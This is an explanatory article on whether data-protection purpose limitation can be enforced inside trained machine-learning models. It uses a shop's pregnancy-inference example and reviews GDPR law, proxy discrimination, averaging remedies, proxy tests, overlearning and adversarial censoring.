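# Enforcing purpose limitation inside a learned model

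## What purpose limitation asks of a trained model

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law. It requires an organisation to decide why it is collecting personal data before it does so, and forbids it from later using the data in ways that conflict with that purpose. In the European Union, the rule is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* lists versions of it in South African, Chinese and Californian law too. Organisations mostly enforce the rule by controlling who can access which data and by signing contracts about how the data may be used afterwards. Machine learning makes enforcement harder, because a model trained on personal data can learn far more about people than its developers intended. This raises the question of whether an organisation can also enforce the rule inside the model, in the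 numbers it computes with.

A shop with a loyalty card has a purchase history for every member. It is allowed to use these histories to manage stock. A model forecasts what each member will buy next week, and the shop adds up the forecasts to decide what to order. The shop is not allowed to use the histories to infer which members are pregnant and send them advertising. No member has told the shop about a pregnancy, and its database doesn't record pregnancies, but pregnant customers buy different things, so anyone with the histories can guess who is pregnant. The forecast is the authorised task, W, and pregnancy is the protected information, Z.

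### The rule and the compatibility test

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR has two parts. Purpose specification requires an organisation to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. Compatible use forbids it to process the data further in ways incompatible with those purposes. In its guidance on AI training data, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, explains that "specified" means the organisation must define the purpose as soon as the project starts, "explicit" means people must be able to know and understand it, and "legitimate" means it must fit the organisation's own tasks. The purpose also determines how much data the organisation may collect, how long it may keep them and what it must tell people.

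A new purpose must be compatible with the original one, but need not be identical to it. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, read the article as a two-step test. The organisation first asks whether the new operation has a different purpose and, if it does, whether that purpose is compatible with the old one. New technology alone does not change the purpose. A shop that forecasts stock with a neural network instead of a spreadsheet is still using the data for the same purpose, but it would change the purpose if it trained a recommender system on addresses it had collected to deliver parcels.

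For a changed purpose, Article 6(4) lists five factors. The controller (the GDPR's word for whoever decides on the why and how of the processing) has to take them into account unless the person has consented or a specific law allows the new use:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller;
- the nature of the data, in particular whether they fall into a special category such as health;
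- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

Pregnancy advertising does badly on this list. Ordering the right amount of milk has little to do with singling out customers for advertising, and a member who shows a card at the till hardly expects to be singled out. Pregnancy is a matter of health. The consequences can be serious, since a leaflet may reach a household where nobody else knows. Pseudonymisation does not help much, because the advertising has to reach the actual person. Searching the same purchase histories to warn everyone who bought a contaminated baby food is also a new purpose, but it would very likely pass.

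The factors have no weights or threshold. A lawyer can apply them to the shop in a paragraph, but a training procedure needs something it can compute. In practice, somebody has to answer the legal question first and give the engineers a result, such as that forecasts are allowed but inferring pregnancy is not.

### Why training strains the rule

A purchase history in a database is used only when someone writes a query, and the query usually shows what that person wants. Training a model on the same history leaves no such record. It adjusts the model's weights, often millions of numbers, until the forecasts are good, and the weights capture whatever regularities help with forecasting, including ones nobody asked for. The same weights can then be used for other tasks. Funta and Kohlenz treat training, validation and application as legally separate stages, any of which may bring a change of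 purpose. They see a structural conflict because the GDPR requires a purpose fixed in advance, while nobody can fully determine in advance what a machine learning system will find.

They also doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to count as a purpose. Engineers regard it as a method, whereas a purpose has to let customers foresee what will happen to their data. A customer who reads "we use your purchases to train models" learns almost nothing about that.

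Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, disagree with critics of purpose limitation. Among those critics, Mayer-Schönberger and Padova held that big data reaches its potential only if organisations gather data on an unprecedented scale and reuse them repeatedly for different purposes. Moerel and Prins wrote in 2016 that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned". Much of Biega and Finck's reply is empirical. More data brings diminishing returns in personalised search, machine translation and image recognition. In simulations, search and recommendation systems still personalised well after researchers randomly shuffled the queries or ratings in user profiles.

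This is good evidence for data minimisation, the neighbouring principle that an organisation should process no more data than it needs. It is weaker evidence for purpose limitation, because a shop might discard half of its purchase histories, lose little accuracy in its forecasts, and still be able to pick out pregnant members from the other half. Biega and Finck observe that rich behavioural data allow inferences about attributes that appear nowhere in the data, which makes it hard to judge the implications of processing at the outset. They see four obstacles to putting the two principles into practice, which are the difficulty of measuring legal concepts, conflicts with other parts of the GDPR such as fairness, the resources needed to remove personal data from trained models, and weak enforcement.

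The CNIL has been fairly concrete about the vagueness problem. If the developer already knows the operational use, the development purpose follows from it. The CNIL's example is an organisation that collects photographs of trains with passengers on board to train an algorithm that measures how crowded the trains are. The shop's forecasting model is another such case. If the system is general-purpose and the developer cannot list its uses, the stated purpose must name both the type of system and the capabilities that the developer can reasonably foresee. "Development of a generative AI model" fails because it leaves out the capabilities, as does "Development of a model to identify a person's age" because it leaves out the type. A purpose would pass if it described a large language model that answers questions, drafts letters and code, translates and summarises, or a voice recognition model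 that identifies speakers and their language, age and gender.

The voice example shows that specification alone restricts little. A developer who openly declares a sensitive capability has met this requirement, and the rest depends on what deployers do with it. The CNIL also recommends, but does not require, naming the riskiest capabilities, the conditions of use and any functions the developer has excluded by design. One of its examples of exclusion by design is a classifier with a fixed list of classes, which cannot report anything outside that list. The shop's equivalent is a model that outputs only product quantities. Such a model cannot print the word "pregnant", but it may still compute something very close to pregnancy while forecasting nappy quantities, and the fixed list of outputs does not prevent this.

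Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, want purpose limitation to apply to trained models as well as to data. Data protection law covers personal data, and lawyers do not commonly count a trained model's weights as personal data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe a university hospital that trains a model to predict depression or anxiety disorders from voice recordings that patients volunteered for clinical research. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not stop the hospital from selling it to an insurer, which can run it on people who phone its hotline. The GDPR does apply once the insurer scores an applicant, but applicants who refuse consent will not get the insurance.

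Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two definitions. Under purpose limitation for models, an organisation may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Under purpose limitation for training datasets, it may train a model on a dataset only if it can prove what those original purposes were, and only if the training and use of the model follow them. This duty of proof would also apply to anonymous data. Developers of models with a high-risk secondary use would register with a supervisory authority.

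This is a proposal for new law, and it is demanding because it covers indirect reuse. The insurer might build the voice model into a larger risk score without ever storing or outputting a diagnosis, which Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier regard as no less critical. Because a register entry will not reveal this use, an inspector enforcing the ban would have to find a psychiatric prediction among the intermediate steps of someone else's model.

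### The law at the end of 2026

Regulators have not gone that far. The latest relevant text from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, is *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft of 7 July 2026. Its passage on purpose limitation restates Article 5(1)(b) and refers readers to the Board's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Elsewhere, the Board recommends that developers who have not yet decided on the precise use of a general-purpose model refer to the objective of the development, namely whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. This advice concerns the developer's legitimate interest, which the Board distinguishes from the purpose, and it is much looser than the CNIL's formula.

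The Board says more about what a model can do with data once it has been trained on them. It warns that information a model has memorised "could be used directly for arbitrary purposes" and that models could infer further facts about individuals. It also concedes that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. For special categories of data, it expects filters before collection, deletion from the datasets afterwards, resistance to attacks that extract data from the model, output filters, and constant monitoring of outputs. It lists unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, as something to consider in the longer term. The Board adds that unlearning algorithms may replace output filters or retraining if they can one day guarantee deletion.

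This draft does not cover the shop, because the guidelines apply to data that a private organisation scrapes from external sources, not to its own personal data. A different set of guidelines, on the further use of data by AI models, should be more relevant to the shop. Newman (2026), in *AI model developers to see EU privacy watchdogs’ guidelines*, reported in April that the Board planned to publish them by the end of the year, after the Dutch authority had issued its own.

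Meanwhile the EU institutions are negotiating changes to the GDPR itself. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, includes a clause on AI, Article 88c in the Commission's numbering. It would let organisations process personal data without consent to develop and operate AI, on the basis of legitimate interest, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh their own. Member states have changed their minds about this clause. A compromise text of 15 April rejected it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October the Council of the EU announced an agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, finds the idea in it again, as Article 88 bis. People would keep a right to object, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training,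 weniger Datenschutz*, who adds that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Member states also rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

None of this is law. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before three-way talks can begin, and in October observers expected it to do so in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful. *Digital Omnibus*, a notice of 7 December 2026 from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament has paused its negotiations after a split within its largest group, the EPP.

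Even if the AI clause passes, purpose limitation remains a separate requirement. Legitimate interest is a ground for processing data at all, while Article 5(1)(b) restricts what the processing may be for. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), an earlier draft dated 20 February, made explicit that a controller relying on legitimate interest would still have to meet every other requirement and principle of the GDPR. The October position has superseded that draft, but one of its recitals applies directly to trained models. If a controller could remove sensitive data from a model's memory only by re-engineering the model, it should protect the data from "being used to infer outputs". This requirement concerns the steps between input and output, which the usual controls do not cover.

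### The policy layer

Those controls form the policy layer, which is everything that enforces a purpose from outside the model's computation. The shop might start with purpose-tagged access control, labelling its table of purchases "stock management". Any program that reads the table must first declare a purpose. The database compares that purpose with the label, grants or refuses access, and logs the request. It refuses an analyst who declares "advertising". If the analyst gets access by falsely declaring "stock management", the log keeps the declaration for an auditor to find.

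Contracts and licences extend the restriction to other organisations. The CNIL wants developers of general-purpose systems to remind users that they must define their own purpose. The EDPB includes contractual limits on problematic content among the safeguards in one of its examples of acceptable scraping. Filters work on the data. Pattern matching can strip telephone and social security numbers from text before training, and an output filter can block an answer that reveals someone's illness.

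When the stock team trains its forecasting model, the training job declares its purpose as "stock management", which matches the table's label, so the database grants access. Training stores regularities from the data in the model's weights, but the table's label doesn't carry over to them. The shop can label the model file too, but that label applies to the whole file and doesn't describe what the model computes. If one of the model's internal numbers rises whenever a member is pregnant, the log will still show only a stock job reading stock data.

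Suppose the marketing team then asks for a list of members likely to respond to an offer on nappies, and a colleague sorts the members by the model's forecast. An output filter that searches for health terms would find only product codes and scores. Deleting a pregnancy column beforehand would not have been possible, because the data never had one and ordinary purchases act as proxies for pregnancy. An access system with strict labels on model outputs might refuse the request, which is useful, but it would do so because of who is asking and why. It could not tell whether the forecast depends on pregnancy.

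### Three meanings of "inside the model"

An engineer enforcing the rule inside the model needs to know which of three things the shop wants. The shop might want the model to contain none of the protected information, so that nobody can read pregnancy from its internal numbers. It might let the model contain the information but not use it in decisions. Or it might want the model to carry no influence from certain data, as if it had never been trained on them. The GDPR gives some support to each. Its definition of processing covers storage as well as use, and Article 17 requires controllers to erase data they have processed unlawfully. How far any of this applies to a model's weights is disputed.

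Testing whether a model holds the information takes some vocabulary. The shop's neural network works in two stages. It turns a member's purchase history X into a list of, say, 128 numbers, and then computes the forecast from that list. The list is the representation, or embedding, E:

E = f(X), forecast of W = g(E)

Members with similar habits get similar lists. To find out whether E contains information about pregnancy, an auditor trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict Z from E, using members whose status she knows. She then tests the probe on members who were not in the training data. This is awkward because the auditor needs exactly the data that the shop is not supposed to have. Biega and Finck mention a related finding that services which minimise sensitive attributes have more difficulty auditing themselves for fairness.

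The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one pregnant member and one other member at random. The AUROC is the chance that the probe gives the pregnant member the higher score s, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

Here s₁ is the pregnant member's score and s₀ is the other member's. If two pregnant members score 0.9 and 0.4, and three others score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probe ranks five of the six pairs correctly (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be misleading because few members are pregnant at any one time. A probe that called nobody pregnant would be right about almost everyone, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

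A high AUROC on new members shows that the information is there. A value near 0.5 shows only that this probe, with this much training data, did not find it, so a more flexible probe still might.

A probe also cannot show whether the model uses the information it encodes. Pregnancy may be easy to read from E even if g's forecasts do not depend on it. To test for use, the auditor has to change the part of the computation that tracks pregnancy, leave the rest alone, and see whether the forecasts change. If the shop is worried only that the forecasting model treats pregnant members differently, it is enough that the model does not use the information. But if the shop is worried that marketing will one day get access to the representations, they must not contain the information at all.

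Influence depends on which data shaped the weights. Suppose a thousand members had objected to the use of their data and the shop trained on their histories anyway. The natural comparison is a model that the shop retrains from scratch without those histories. The thousand members have no influence on the retrained model, but a probe may well detect pregnancy from its representations as easily as before, because the remaining members' purchases contain the same pattern. Conversely, histories that the shop had no right to use may still have shaped a model's weights even if no probe can detect pregnancy from its representations.

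## How forbidden information returns through correlated data

The shop never recorded pregnancies, but many organisations do hold attributes they may not use. A European insurer may know every customer's sex, but EU law forbids it to set prices by sex. Deleting that column before training usually fails as a precaution because other columns carry the same information. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives two examples for gender: a first name on a CV, which can reveal it alone, and a browsing history, which reveals it through a combination of visits. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, follows the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst in listing proxies among five ways a system can discriminate unintentionally.

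Facebook let advertisers upload a list of people and find other users like them. To settle a lawsuit over housing discrimination, it built a second version of this tool for housing, credit and job ads, which ignored age, gender, relationship status, postcode and several other profile fields. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, drew lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, gave the same lists to both versions and ran the same ad to the resulting audiences. With an all-female list, women received 96.1% of the old tool's ad deliveries and 91.2% of the new one's. With an all-male list, men received over 99% and over 95% respectively. Facebook's delivery system adds some skew (a list that was half men reached about 70% men), but this should affect both versions equally. Online behaviour was enough for the new tool to find more women, and the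 researchers did not think Facebook had built it incorrectly.

### Where the deleted column goes

A linear model shows the mechanism. Suppose that an outcome W depends on a permitted feature X and on the protected attribute Z, plus an error unrelated to either:

W = bX + cZ + error

If Z is missing, a regression of W on X alone gives X the slope Cov(X, W)/Var(X). Substituting the first formula for W gives

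slope = b + c · Cov(X, Z)/Var(X)

Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. The ratio Cov(X, Z)/Var(X) is the slope of a regression that predicts Z from X, so the model in effect predicts Z from X and applies the weight c to that prediction. With b = 1, c = 2 and a ratio of 0.5, the slope on X doubles from 1 to 2, and the increase comes from Z's effect on the outcome. The bias disappears only if Z doesn't affect the outcome or is uncorrelated with X.

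This effect can be small in real data. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, studied 264,379 cases of Black and white men in New York City released before trial. They predicted who would fail to appear in court, using inputs much like those of a widely used risk tool that excludes race. Every input was correlated with race. When they dropped race from their regression, the effect of a drink-driving charge went from −6.4 to −7.2 percentage points. White defendants were three times as likely to face such a charge (12% against 4%), so the charge partly stood in for being white. Most other coefficients moved less, as the formula predicts when c is small. Race added only 3.5 points to the risk.

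Nonlinear models do the same thing. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, write the best prediction without Z as

E[W | X] = Σ E[W | X, z] · P(z | X)

where the sum runs over the possible values z. The formula takes the forecasts that a model with access to Z would make and weights each by the probability of that value given X. Nobody has to program this guess. A model that minimises its prediction error without Z will approximate it.

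Suppose that pregnant members of the shop spend €5 a month on nappies and everyone else spends €1, whether or not they buy unscented lotion. Five per cent of members are pregnant. Ten per cent buy the lotion, and 30% of those buyers are pregnant, compared with about 2.2% of the other members. A model given only lotion purchases forecasts 0.7 × €1 + 0.3 × €5 = €2.20 for a lotion buyer and about €1.09 for anyone else. Buying lotion adds no information about nappy spending once pregnancy is known, yet it doubles the forecast here. If marketing sorts members by this forecast, lotion buyers rank first.

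### Averaging the attribute out

The best-known remedy runs against intuition, because it puts the forbidden attribute back into training. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed it for settings such as the profiling of unemployed workers, and Lindholm and three co-authors developed it for insurance. The modeller first trains on X and Z together, so that Z gets its own weight and X has no reason to stand in for it. At prediction time the modeller ignores the person's actual Z and averages over everyone's:

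forecast = Σ E[W | X, z] · P(z)

Replacing P(z | X) with P(z) is the only change, and it removes the guess about z. In the linear example the slope on X returns to 1. In the shop, the forecast for every member becomes 0.95 × €1 + 0.05 × €5 = €1.20, so marketing can no longer use it to find the pregnant ones. The stock order doesn't change, because pregnancy adds the same €4 whether or not a member buys lotion, and the total for a thousand members is therefore €1,200 under either method. Where the effects interact, plain averaging can shift the total, and Lindholm and colleagues allow other weights in place of P(z) to correct for this. Their method works with any prediction model and doesn't require the modeller to find the proxies first.

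To average over pregnancy, the shop needs a believable forecast for each member as if pregnant, including a member who buys only razor blades and beer. If no pregnant member shops like that, the model has to extrapolate. Altenburger and Ho, in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, found that this may limit the remedy when the groups have distinct distributions of predictors, and that common machine-learning techniques make the problem worse. They studied the use of consumer data to target food-safety inspections, which can disproportionately harm Asian restaurants.

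The remedy also assumes that X is accurate. If police arrest Black people more readily, a criminal record is a distorted measure of conduct, and averaging over race at the end does not correct the distortion. Yang and Dobbie therefore offer a second method, which estimates the weights from white defendants only and applies them to everyone, but it helps only if white defendants' records are accurate.

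Averaging also does not make the output independent of Z. Lindholm and colleagues, in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), construct a case with two permitted features in which the expected claim equals the first feature and Z adds nothing once both are known. The fair price therefore equals the first feature and contains no proxy discrimination. But the first feature has a correlation of 0.1 with Z, so prices still differ somewhat between groups, and someone who sees only the prices can learn a little about Z. The price fails the three most popular group-fairness tests, including the simplest, which requires prices to have the same distribution in every group. Satisfying that test here would mean charging everyone the same.

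A model that averages out Z may hold more information about Z than a model that never saw it. The network in Lindholm and colleagues' insurance method takes only permitted features as inputs, but it produces a separate forecast for each value of Z and also learns to predict Z. This lets an insurer train the network when Z is known for only part of its portfolio. On synthetic data, the network was about as accurate as a conventional one when the Z labels were complete, and much more accurate when many were missing. A shop that adopted this method would be training its forecasting model to predict pregnancy, so the method can't be used where the model must not contain that information.

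Like a probe, the method needs pregnancy labels for at least some members. US law may prevent the use of such labels. Yang and Dobbie knew of nobody who used either of their methods in practice, which they attribute to a formalistic reading of the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause that prohibits using race at any stage. They argue that using race only in training should be lawful. Insurance researchers have kept working on the method. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts it to attributes that insurers hold only in privatised form, and *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) extends the general approach to several protected attributes at once.

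### Testing one feature at a time

Lenders more often look for suspicious features and remove them. Some keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, but there is no agreed measure of what belongs on the red list. Sharma (2026) proposed one in November in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods.

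The test divides a feature's values into regions, for example tenths of the income distribution, and computes the share of group members in each. It flags the feature if the share in any region reaches a threshold T:

max P(Z = 1 | X in region) ≥ T

A single threshold such as 95% would treat groups unequally. To see why, let π be the group's share of the whole dataset, and let B be the number of times likelier a member is than a non-member to fall in the region. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership inside the region are B · π/(1 − π). Sharma fixes B, the strength of the evidence, and lets the threshold follow from it:

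T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ)

For a group that makes up 3% of the data, B = 19 gives T = 0.57/(0.97 + 0.57), or about 37%. With a fixed cut-off of 95%, B would have to reach about 614 for the same group, so a feature could expose the group rather badly and still pass.

| Group's share of the data | B that a fixed 95% cut-off demands | Threshold T at B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
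| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

Checking the values of a feature that most reveal group membership catches problems that averages miss. In one synthetic feature, Sharma concentrated a group that made up 20% of the records in a narrow band in the middle of the range. At the strongest setting, about 91% of the records in the band belonged to the group, but the feature's correlation with membership was 0.02 and its AUROC was 0.52, which would look harmless in a report. In the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records, the test flagged Vietnam as a country of birth because 98% of the 86 people born there were Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information, a common measure of overall association, ranked "United States" above Vietnam, although only 1% of people born in the United States belonged to that group.

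The test is less accurate near its threshold. Sharma built some features so that their most revealing region was exactly at T = 0.826, but the measured value averaged between 0.74 and 0.81, which is a pass. Someone has to choose B, and the choice matters a great deal. Lenders also rarely know their applicants' race and have to impute it.

Sharma offers an alternative to deleting a flagged feature. A second model, the adjuster, uses a person's other features to compute a correction to add to the flagged one. Training reduces the highest concentration of group members in any region and penalises large corrections. The adjuster needs Z only during training. On synthetic data, it cut the peak concentration by 35% to 72%, and every flagged feature then passed. Where the feature had been a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost.

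The result on real data is more modest. In Californian census data, Sharma used education to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Low education was a proxy for the census category "some other race" only at B = 3, and at B = 19 the adjuster would have left it unchanged. Deleting education lowered the AUROC from 0.896 to 0.887, a loss of about 0.01. At the settings that noticeably reduced the concentration, the adjuster avoided between half and nine tenths of that loss.

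The bigger problem for purpose limitation is that features can jointly reveal Z. Suppose that 5% of members are pregnant, so T is 50% at B = 19. Suppose also that four products are each five times as common among pregnant members as among others, and that purchases of the four are independent within each group. Each product alone raises the probability of pregnancy to only 21%, well below T, so all four pass. But a member who buys all four is pregnant with a probability of 97%, because the four likelihood ratios multiply to 5⁴ = 625.

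Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only single proxies, and suggests that lenders address joint ones by checking outcomes for disparities between groups. The adjuster itself relies on joint proxies. It can correct a flagged feature only because the other features together contain information about group membership, and the lending model still receives all of those features. Testing combinations directly would be hard, since a thousand products form about 41 billion sets of four. It also wouldn't show whether the model's computation uses any given combination.

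### Proxies that people do not see

A review of features assumes that somebody can name them, but an X-ray has only pixels. For *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race and tested them on data from other sources too. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists do not know how to read race from such images. None of the obvious explanations the researchers tested predicted race nearly as well. Body-mass index had an AUROC of 0.55, and disease distribution and breast density each reached 0.61. The networks still worked when the researchers filtered out either the fine detail or the coarse shapes, so there was no particular part of the image to delete.

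Part of the racial signal in chest X-rays may come from the equipment. In 2024 Lotter found that technical settings for taking and processing the X-rays influenced models' predictions of race, and that correcting for differences in these settings reduced a bias in diagnosis. These findings don't show that an ordinary diagnostic model uses race. Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to detect race, much as an auditor trains a probe.

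Text has a similar problem. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted over a million Reddit comments into embeddings and trained simple classifiers on them. For gender, living in the US and being under 25, the classifiers' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) were about 0.25 higher than those from always guessing the most common answer. These figures overstate how well the method works in general, because they kept only the most promising pairs of forum and attribute. Some users also state their gender outright, so the gender result may not depend only on proxies.

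Dialect can change what a language model decides. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and Standard American English that did not mention race. The models convicted 68.7% of hypothetical defendants whose texts were in African American English and 62.1% of those whose texts were in Standard American English. In 2025 Bui and colleagues reported that models also discriminate against speakers of German dialects. A 2026 study by Kondapally and colleagues, which Sharma cites, found that the bias grows when a model compares texts in different dialects.

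*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), the newest study of ordinary conversations, suggests that language models do not work out who is writing and then treat them accordingly. The researchers took about 34,500 real conversations whose participants had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. They added questions about salary, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of each conversation and compared the answers of three open-weight models. Where groups differed significantly, the gap in recommended salary between the two most distant groups averaged about $360, while the gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000.

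The models were also poor at recognising the groups. Probes on two of them did only slightly better than chance. A larger model, Kimi K2.6, did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. The topic of conversation was the best predictor of the advice. People who had chatted about luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and people who had talked about looking for a job got lower ones. Younger users talk about job searches more often, so they receive slightly lower figures on average. When the researchers added topic to their regressions, the weight of the demographic attributes shrank by about 14%, so topic explains only part of the group differences.

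This is a variant of omitted-variable bias in which the topic affects the answer whether or not the model has inferred the user's age. Deleting every trace of age from the model's representations might therefore leave the gap in place. Telling the models to ignore user characteristics helped only with the political questions. The study used fairly small models with their reasoning switched off, and a stronger model might well infer more. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models came close to human performance at inferring personal attributes from social media posts.

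### Whether an inferred attribute counts in law

The EU Court of Justice has largely treated inferred attributes like recorded ones under the GDPR's rules on special categories of data. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, which an ethics commission would publish online. A name is not sensitive in itself, but together with the declarant's own name it can reveal sexual orientation. On 1 August 2022 the Court held that publishing the partner's name amounts to processing special-category data, because the GDPR also protects data that reveal such facts indirectly, through comparison or deduction. Article 9 prohibits this processing unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

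Case C-21/23, decided on 4 October 2024, concerned a pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The EU Court of Justice held that the customers' order details were health data, even though it was only probable that the customers were buying the medicines for themselves.

If purchase histories count as health data on the same reasoning, the shop needs an Article 9 exception before it trains any model on them, including the stock forecast. The compatibility test for any new purpose also becomes harder to pass. But neither case involved a trained model, and both concerned inferences that a person could make at a glance. An order for a medicine points fairly directly to an illness, whereas unscented lotion points to pregnancy three times in ten, and only for someone who has analysed thousands of other baskets. Neither judgment sets how probable such an inference must be before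 the data counts as health data.

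## Training a representation for one task only

A neural network that learns one task usually also learns to recognise other things. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, call this overlearning. They trained seven models on fairly harmless tasks, took the representation E just before each model's output, and trained a probe to read a different attribute from it. The table compares the probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common value. The last two columns are for models they also trained to hide the attribute, either against an adversary or with an information bottleneck.

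| Authorised task W | Attribute Z | Guessing | Probe | Probe after adversary | Probe after bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Gender of a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| Age of a tweet's author | Which author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | not tested |
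| Score in a review | Which author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | not tested |
| Mortality risk from health records | Age band | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 26.6% |
| Identity of a face | Whether two faces share a photo | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 82.0% |

In some rows a little leakage is unavoidable because the attribute determines the task's answer. A kitchen is always indoors, and knowing who a person is reveals their gender. But knowing the gender could raise the accuracy of guessing among the 500 people from 1.4% to 2.8% at most, and the probe reached 33.7%. Race and gender were almost unrelated in the face data, yet the gender model still revealed race, and did so nearly as well (61% to 62%) when every face in its training set was of the same race. Censoring methods cannot help in that case because they need training examples in which the attribute varies.

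A model's owner can also turn it to a new purpose. Song and Shmatikov kept the early layers of their models, attached new final layers and fine-tuned the result on a set 2% to 10% the size of the original training data. The fine-tuned gender model was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate at identifying individuals than a model trained from scratch on the same small set. The gain was 7 to 13 points for identifying who wrote a tweet. There was no consistent gain on the health records. If the shop's forecasting model behaves like the first two, marketing would need far fewer customers with known pregnancies to build a pregnancy detector.

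Similarity in the early layers partly explains this. In the face data, the early layers of a gender model and of a model trained on the sensitive attribute computed very similar features from early in training. Song and Shmatikov conclude that nobody can list everything a trained model has learned, so regulators should control how people apply models and accept that models may recognise sensitive attributes.

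Attempts to hide the attribute had mixed results. On tweets, adversarial training cut age-prediction accuracy from 76% to 58%, yet the probe still identified the author 34% of the time. Song and Shmatikov conclude from such results that censoring either damages the task or leaves the attribute predictable from the representation. Their own scene model seems to be an exception, because the bottleneck reduced the probe's accuracy almost to chance and lowered task accuracy by only 1.6 points.

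Song and Shmatikov also tested whether an attacker could undo the censoring. The attacker trains an uncensored model on other data, then learns a transformation that makes censored representations resemble uncensored ones. For the 500 people, the attack raised accuracy after adversarial training from 30.2% to 40.4%, higher than the ordinary probe's accuracy on the uncensored model. For scene types after the bottleneck, it reached only 3.1%. Censoring the last layer also leaves the earlier layers available for repurposing. When they censored the first layer at full strength, the gender model's accuracy fell by 45 points.

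### Training against an adversary

Adversarial censoring adds a third network to the shop's encoder f and forecaster g. This adversary, a, predicts Z from E, so it is a probe that trains alongside the model, and it needs members whose pregnancy status the shop knows. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to lower its loss, L_Z. It adjusts the encoder and the forecaster to lower

L_W(g(f(X)), W) − λ · L_Z(a(f(X)), Z)

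The first term is the forecasting loss. Because of the minus sign, the total falls when the adversary does badly, and λ sets how much that counts.

Engineers often implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. On the forward pass, the layer passes E through unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. Suppose a small increase in one encoder weight would lower the forecasting loss by 1 unit and the adversary's loss by 2. With λ = 1, the combined change is −1 + 2 = +1, so training lowers the weight and the forecasts get slightly worse. With λ = 0.25, the change is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so training raises the weight. λ therefore determines whether the encoder keeps information that helps both the forecast and the adversary.

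A representation can still carry a protected attribute after the adversary trained to detect it has fallen to chance, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network on about 166,000 tweets to predict sentiment, with African American English and Standard American English, their stand-ins for race, equally common in both sentiment classes. Without an adversary, a probe identified the dialect with 64.5% accuracy. When they added one, its accuracy soon dropped to about 50% and stayed there. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that the encoder had never seen.

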